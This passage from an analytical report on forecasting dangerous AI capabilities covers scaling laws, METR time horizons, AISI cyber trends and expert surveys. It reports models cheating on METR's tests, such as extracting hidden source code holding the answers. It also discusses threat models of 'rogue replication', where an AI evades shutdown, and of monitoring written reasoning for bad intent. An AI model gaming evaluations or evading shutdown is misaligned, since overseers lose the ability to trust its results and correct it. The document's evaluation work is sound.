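$L$ is the model's loss from its main training run, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $A$ is the slope of the improvement. $E(d)$ is the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on $d$ examples, and $k$, $\gamma$ and $c$ are constants. The researchers fit the curve using various amounts of fine-tuning data, then extend it down to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt. This gives an estimate of the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

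They fitted the formula on models with 3 billion weights and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion, which had started to beat guessing. By withholding the later versions of the small model, they also measured how early the method could give a correct warning:

| Task | Lead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge and professional questions) | 4.3x |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9x |
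| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9x |

The lead on the first two tasks is about the same as Anthropic's original testing interval of 4x, which is hardly enough time to build a major safeguard. Snell and colleagues note that their lead is far shorter than the thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which OpenAI could make because its small models already solved some of the problems.

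For a harder case, they used the Llama 2 models, which solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights.

To apply the method to a dangerous ability, a developer would need examples of the dangerous task and would have to train its own models on them. OpenAI did something close to this before releasing gpt-oss. The method may be less suitable for long attacks that combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may not teach a model to combine those skills. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability appears, so it is hard to predict when the method will fail.

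### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made prominent the belief that some abilities appear without warning. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a model could exceed a safety buffer between one test and the next.

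*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come from how researchers choose to score the models. Suppose a model adds two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. If only fully correct answers count, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but a score for each digit shows steady progress. Quanta Magazine reports that the three researchers found this pattern when they rescored language models on addition.

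Ruan and colleagues found that apparent jumps can also come from plotting too few models. With only five models spread over a very wide range of compute, a smooth but steep curve can look like a step. When they plotted dozens of models, several of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

But smoother scores don't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tasks started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, whether or not the score was continuous. Snell and colleagues still saw a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into those with an ability and those without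 it. An average over many runs may therefore rise smoothly even though each model changes abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same time, though only in small models.

The choice of score therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. For safety, an all-or-nothing score can also be the right one, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has still not broken in. If an attack has ten independent steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 11% to 35%. Testers can predict this jump by measuring the individual steps, as long as they choose the right steps beforehand.

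#### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests are cheap, and developers use them for biology among other subjects, but their scores are a poor basis for forecasts. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong answers. A model first gives every possible text a probability. To get a score, testers discard everything except the listed options and compute the correct option's share:

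$$p_{\text{choices}} = \frac{p(\text{correct option})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)},$$

where $p$ is the model's original probability for an option and the sum covers all the options on the list. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

Suppose more training raises the probability a model gives the correct option from 1% to 2%, and the probability it gives a wrong option from 0.5% to 3%. The model has improved at predicting the correct text but now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

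Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely scores track training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct option's probability tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they recalculated the probability over only the listed options, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities of all the options, didn't restore the relationship. Partial credit can remove an artificial jump in scores, but it doesn't make them predictable if they still depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

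A developer could instead forecast the probability a model assigns to the correct answer and report the multiple-choice score separately. It could also average scores across many tests, which tends to produce clearer trends. An average is less useful for a threshold that depends on one skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Most of these methods rely on the compute and loss of a model's main training run. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which can change a model's capabilities without a corresponding change in that loss.

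*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to look for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. With a stable training method, performance followed an S-shaped curve, and a curve fitted to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the rest. Different training methods levelled off at different levels of performance, so a forecast made for one may not apply to another.

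*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives such a curve as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R(C)$ is performance after reinforcement learning with compute $C$, $R_0$ is performance at the start, and $A$ is the level at which improvement stops. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. The difficulty is that most training runs end long before performance levels off, so their results say little about $A$. Several researchers therefore use a simpler formula,

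$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}},$$

in which $R_0$ is the performance at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the rate of improvement. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts in maths for up to twice the compute used in the fit. Forecasts for coding and planning were less consistent.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a law for mathematical reasoning on models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and extended it to one with 72 billion. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but the advantage shrank with size, and the 32-billion model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, but for programs that play two computer games. The choice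 of score mattered here too, as Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, were much more predictable than average points per game.

These results come from maths, coding, planning and games, and OpenAI's and Meta's published forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 also covered ordinary benchmarks. None of this shows whether any developer uses such laws to forecast dangerous capabilities. Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous capability to study this way, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and reward the model for it. But the closest skill in these studies is coding, where the forecasts were less consistent than in maths.

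## Extending measured trends over time

Forecasting with a scaling law requires knowing how much compute went into a model, which most frontier developers no longer publish. A simpler method is to plot the capabilities of successive models against their release dates and extend the trend line. The release date stands in for all the sources of improvement, including larger training runs, better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Anyone can make such a forecast from public information. But the trend line doesn't explain why capabilities are rising, so forecasters can't use it to predict when progress might speed up or stall.

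Many of these forecasts use time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR introduced the metric in March 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. When it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates. A model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

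METR expects a model to succeed less often on longer tasks, so it fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

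$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. The model completes about half of tasks that take a person 12 hours, yet still fails about one in five that take little more than an hour. Which figure matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again after a failure may need only 50% reliability, while a model working unsupervised for weeks would need much more than 80%.

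People often misread the measure. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor, and probably take longer than someone who already knows the code, so the model can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for 12 hours either. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

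### From a doubling time to a forecast

If time horizons grow exponentially and double every $d$ days, a model released $t$ days after one with horizon $h_0$ should have a horizon of

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

To find out when models will reach some level $h^*$, the forecaster solves for the time:

$$t = d\log_2\frac{h^*}{h_0}.$$

METR assumes exponential growth because an exponential curve fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It decided against a curve that levels off because the data showed no slowdown. The early part of such a curve also looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This reasoning is fair, but it means the forecast can't include a slowdown until one has happened.

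The result also depends on where the trend begins. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The best model in the table was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out 73 days later. With the shortest doubling time, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

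$$320 \times 2^{73/89} \approx 565 \text{ minutes},$$

or about 9.4 hours. The other doubling times give lower forecasts, and the differences grow quickly with distance:

| Doubling time | After 73 days | After one year | After two years | 40-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | August 2026 |
| 131 days | 7.8 hours | 37 hours | 254 hours | December 2026 |
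| 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 19 hours | 70 hours | June 2027 |

METR later reported 11 hours and 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, 27% above the highest forecast. The measurements are too imprecise to show that progress had sped up again.

METR had changed its method in between. Its software had included a term that made the fitted curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. When METR removed this term in March 2026, recent values fell by up to 20%, and Opus 4.5's fell to about 4.9 hours. The fastest forecast from that starting point would have been about 8.7 hours, so this correction makes the miss larger than it first appears.

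The first estimate was also very uncertain, as METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Across that interval, the 89-day doubling time would give 5 to 21 hours for Opus 4.6, a much wider range than the three forecasts' 6.9 to 9.4 hours. Metavert lists an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6's measured horizon. These intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the comparison, because both models took largely the same test, and a test that overestimates one model's horizon probably overestimates the other's. Still, one new model isn't enough to show which doubling time is right.

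Which forecast looks best can depend on a handful of tasks. The fastest forecast looks best when the tasks METR has made public are included. When METR left them out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, between the two slower forecasts. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate, so either choice of tasks is reasonable.

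#### Why the trend moves when the tests change

METR's January estimates used a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for an early version of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Part of the apparent speedup therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

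The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out either no change or a 60% reduction.

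A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The horizon comes from a logistic curve, which assigns a very low probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Removing them made the curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

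If every measured time horizon were off by the same percentage, the doubling time wouldn't change. But several of these errors affect strong models more than weak ones, which distorts the forecast.

### METR's forecasts for OpenAI

In 2025 METR began using the trend to assess whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. The two dangers it considered were that AI systems would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and that they would acquire money and computers, keep them and evade attempts to shut them down ("rogue replication"). Because both can arise before a model is released, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the capabilities of the models OpenAI would have some months later.

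The first attempt, in August 2025, concerned GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls it a big step forward in assessing the risk from a new model and its near-future successors. METR concluded that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to either danger. It defined incremental as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without meaningful changes in the model's design or in what it could access. The forecast gave no calendar date and did not estimate how soon a larger improvement might arrive. METR acknowledged that the definition was circular and said it would use inputs such as time or compute in future forecasts.

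It did so three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In its report on that model, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 350, and projected six months ahead:

1. It drew many random samples from its data. Each gave one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and one plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each sample it started the growth 60 days before the measurement, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally for two months.
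3. For every future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, so that only one sample in 40 lay higher.

The upper projection for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR believed most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its limit.

METR then compared this limit with what the two dangers would require. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half of the tasks longer than that, and METR expected its 80% horizon to be around four times shorter. For a tenfold speed-up, people could spend at most a tenth of the original time on the work. METR thought that just reviewing and correcting the code would often take longer than that, so the AI would have to do nearly all of the engineering with minimal oversight. Rogue replication would require a model to cope with fraud investigators and police, but agents that could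 solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI models over the six months was very low. However, it could not rule out a break in the trend, and it relied on several unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically.

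By the end of the period, the OpenAI models that METR had measured were well below the projection. Metavert lists GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at about 5.9 hours. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours, or 13 hours, which is still just under the limit, if attempts that exploited the test code count as successes.

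This is a weak test of the forecast, because a limit set at the 97.5th percentile should almost always hold. The central trend is more informative. A time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes would have grown to about 4.3 hours by 10 April if it doubled every seven months, and to about 6 hours if it doubled every four. GPT-5.4's time horizon is between those two figures, although METR had switched to its new suite by then. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available for testing by May, but in August METR still listed it among the models without a time horizon.

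The projection applied only to OpenAI. In February Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the upper projection. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that its own tests were unreliable above 16 hours. METR's upper projection would have been much less secure as a forecast for the whole industry.

The weakest step is inferring danger from the length of a time horizon. METR said only that 20 hours was not long enough to be dangerous, without saying what length would be. Its argument is sensible, but nobody can check it by measuring time horizons alone. If a model had reached 25 hours in April, METR would have had to reconsider the whole argument without a threshold to compare that result with.

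### Forecasting benchmark scores from release dates

A forecaster can also predict scores on particular benchmarks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this for the best models available at a given date. Each started from either training compute or the release date. The two simplest predicted the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four, much like the method of Ruan and colleagues, first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. This measure was either the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

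They backtested the methods on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, fitting on older models and predicting newer ones. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

| Step in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date was a better predictor than compute in both methods that used an intermediate step. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. For their actual forecasts, they used the method based on Elo ratings, even though it came second in the backtest, because nearly every public model had a rating. The backtest provided little evidence about long-range forecasts, since some of its test periods were only two months long.

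In February 2025 they applied this method to three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of a human expert. They made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, which can produce very different scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fixed about 33% of the bugs with their simple agent software and 62% with the best public agent software.

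| Benchmark | January 2026, weak elicitation | January 2026, strong elicitation | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume strong elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues warned that all the forecasts might be too cautious, because they had mostly used models released before long reasoning became common to fit them.

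On SWE-bench Verified, the strong forecast of 87% was, if anything, too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. But the benchmark proved unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else might have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

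The forecast of 87% may therefore have been impossible to reach by solving the questions, and a model that did reach it might have memorized the answers. Pimpale and colleagues assumed, as most forecasters would have, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, which doesn't account for broken questions. Nobody can now tell whether their estimate of the underlying ability was right.

The RE-Bench forecast may instead have been too late. METR's own tests include five RE-Bench tasks, which it marks as passed or failed. Opus 4.5 passed one of them every time and each of the other four in between 0% and 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the fourth in 86% of attempts. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scale, so these results aren't conclusive, but they suggest that models came close to expert level well before December 2026.

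### Trends that new models overtook

Britain's AISI tracks a similar trend in cybersecurity, using tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. It measures the trend with the 80% horizon and its lower token limit, 2.5 million per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports two estimates of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated 8 months. Three months later, with newer models included, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. A rise from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, so people planning defences would have two years to prepare at the first rate and about 14 months at the second.

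AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed substantially above either trend. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and always solved the last one when AISI removed the limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

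Before these results, the 4.7-month estimate had looked fairly solid. AISI had recalculated it, leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a good test of whether a trend depends too much on one past result, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend, and the next two didn't. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a law.

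A newer version of the same model can also change the estimate. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one attack and three of ten at the other, which no model had completed before. A chart that plots each model once, at its release date, cannot show this improvement.

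A forecast of how well models do without first writing out their reasoning also seems to have been too low. This ability matters for safety because people can monitor written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 and gave a median prediction that the time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up on an OpenAI model released in September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that the model's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test tasks, but even the lowest value considered, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

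### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A model's 50% horizon is easy to measure when the model solves some tasks of about that length and fails others. Once the model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data, and small changes in the results move that point a lot.

The formula for the curve shows how far. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, as for Opus 4.6, and a tester knows only the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks:

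| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 33 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours |

With about 30 long tasks, ten percentage points is three tasks. Three lucky or unlucky tasks would therefore double the estimate or halve it, and at a doubling time of 89 days that is as much as three months of progress. (A real fit also uses the shorter tasks and adjusts $\beta$, so the exact numbers would differ.)

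METR anticipated the problem in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it calculated the horizon of a hypothetical model that did as well on each task as the best real model had. The result was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours after METR removed some faulty tasks. This was roughly the highest value the suite could measure, and METR's upper projection for the following April was 13 hours and 25 minutes. If OpenAI had reached that projection, METR could barely have confirmed it with the same tests. The new suite of January 2026 doubled the number of long tasks, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that METR needed to build much longer ones.

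By June the tests could no longer give a usable answer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and METR (2026) published three values to show how much depended on that:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
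| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model for a different skill. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

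Cheating affected time horizon estimates much less when models were weaker. Counting it as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 50 minutes. It slightly more than doubled GPT-5.4's horizon and increased GPT-5.6 Sol's at least 24-fold. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. But each long task also counts for more when a model's horizon is near the top of the suite's range, so the same number of disputed attempts would change the estimate more.

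METR still had to reach a conclusion about safety. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That is probably the best anyone could have done, but it reverses the order METR followed in 2025, when it measured a model, confirmed that it was on the trend and then extended the trend. Because the judgement about Sol relied partly on the trend, it can't count as evidence that the trend has continued, and this method would be least reliable for a model that really had jumped ahead.

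A developer faces the same difficulty with any alert threshold expressed as a time horizon. If the threshold is 40 hours and the tests stop being reliable at 16 hours, a result of "above 16 hours" could mean that the model is a year away from the threshold or has already crossed it.

### Longer tasks and messier work

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or time horizon, is doubling roughly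 every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days. Extending the January figures gave a 40-hour horizon in August 2026 at the fastest rate and in December at the middle rate. OpenAI released Astra in September, between those dates. The slowest rate, which uses all the data since 2019, gave a poor forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Forecasters who gave more weight to recent models were closer this time, though the comparison with January is again inexact because of the new tasks.

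The update also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review on two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may still disagree about it.

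A stronger objection is that the trend has little to do with real work even in software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with published data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict, and that the gap is widening. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because those are the ones a program can mark.

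METR agrees with much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks that employees give a model probably changes as it improves. If people give a better model harder work, its success rate can stay flat while its abilities grow. But Naam's evidence does come from the kind of work that would have to speed up if AI were to automate AI research, which METR's original tasks only approximate.

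How much this should lower a forecast depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer is a fairly clear-cut task, so a trend from automatically marked tests may carry over quite well, although AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which is an important difference. For automated AI research, the missing judgement could delay the danger well beyond the date when the trend line for coding tasks reaches a given number of hours. Nobody has a comparable trend line for judgement yet, and forecasters can't get one from that test as long as no model produces a single useful evaluation.

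## Expert judgement and forecasting panels

When there are too few measurements of a capability to fit a trend line, as with research judgement, forecasters have to rely on expert opinion. They also need it because some thresholds are defined only in words, such as replacing an entry-level researcher, and don't correspond exactly to any test score. Even when a score is undisputed, a company can't determine from it alone how much harm to expect. To estimate the chance of an epidemic from a model's result on a virology test, someone has to estimate how many people would try to cause one, how much the model would help them and how many would fail anyway.

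*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, works through a chain of estimates from AI capability to expected deaths, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the operational side of an attack also gives significant results. The report concludes that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The increase amounts to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. An error in any step carries through to the final figure, and evaluators can test only some of the steps.

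Specialists also disagreed about what scores on tests of AI research ability imply about consequences. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

### From a question to a score

A forecast needs a resolution rule, which states in advance what will count as the event having happened. The question "Will AI be dangerous to biosecurity by 2027?" lacks such a rule and could be replaced with "Will a model outscore the best of five teams of virologists on this test by the end of 2027?"

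For its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models in areas such as persuasion, hacking and the ability to spread and sustain themselves. It also commissioned professional forecasters to estimate when a model would first get high scores on these tests. Their median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability. Google DeepMind's later results don't settle whether the forecasts were right. Gemini 3 Pro scored highly on hard hacking challenges in November 2025, within that range of dates, but those challenges came from a newer set than the one the forecasts covered.

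If no test fits the question, the organisers can resolve it by people's later opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median year if it happens. Strictly speaking, this is a forecast of what the panel will believe rather than of whether artificial general intelligence will exist. The distinction is easy to miss, and the institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed an error in how it had presented another question of this type.

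The organisers then combine the answers, usually by taking the median. Suppose five people put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% estimate. Using the median limits the effect of a careless or extreme answer. It also leaves out how worried the most worried expert is, which may matter to a company preparing for a bad outcome.

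For yes-or-no questions, a common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. For quantities, forecasters state quantiles, such as a value they are 90% sure the outcome won't exceed. If $q$ is their forecast for the quantile $\tau$ and $y$ is the outcome, a standard penalty is

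$$S_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

A forecaster who gives 20 as the 90th percentile loses 9 points if the outcome is 30 and only 1 point if it is 10. This scoring discourages forecasters from stating ranges that are too narrow or needlessly wide.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic relied on judgement when it decided to release Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of its thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model scored close to the maximum on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.613 on one suite of research tasks, just above the 0.6 cutoff beyond which Anthropic could no longer use that suite to rule out the ability. According to the system card, Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly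 on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic asked them whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that were inconsistent with this view, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either forecast an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

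In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report and published its findings in May. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, because they "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the original text, so it wrote one review of that text and another that assumed the correction.

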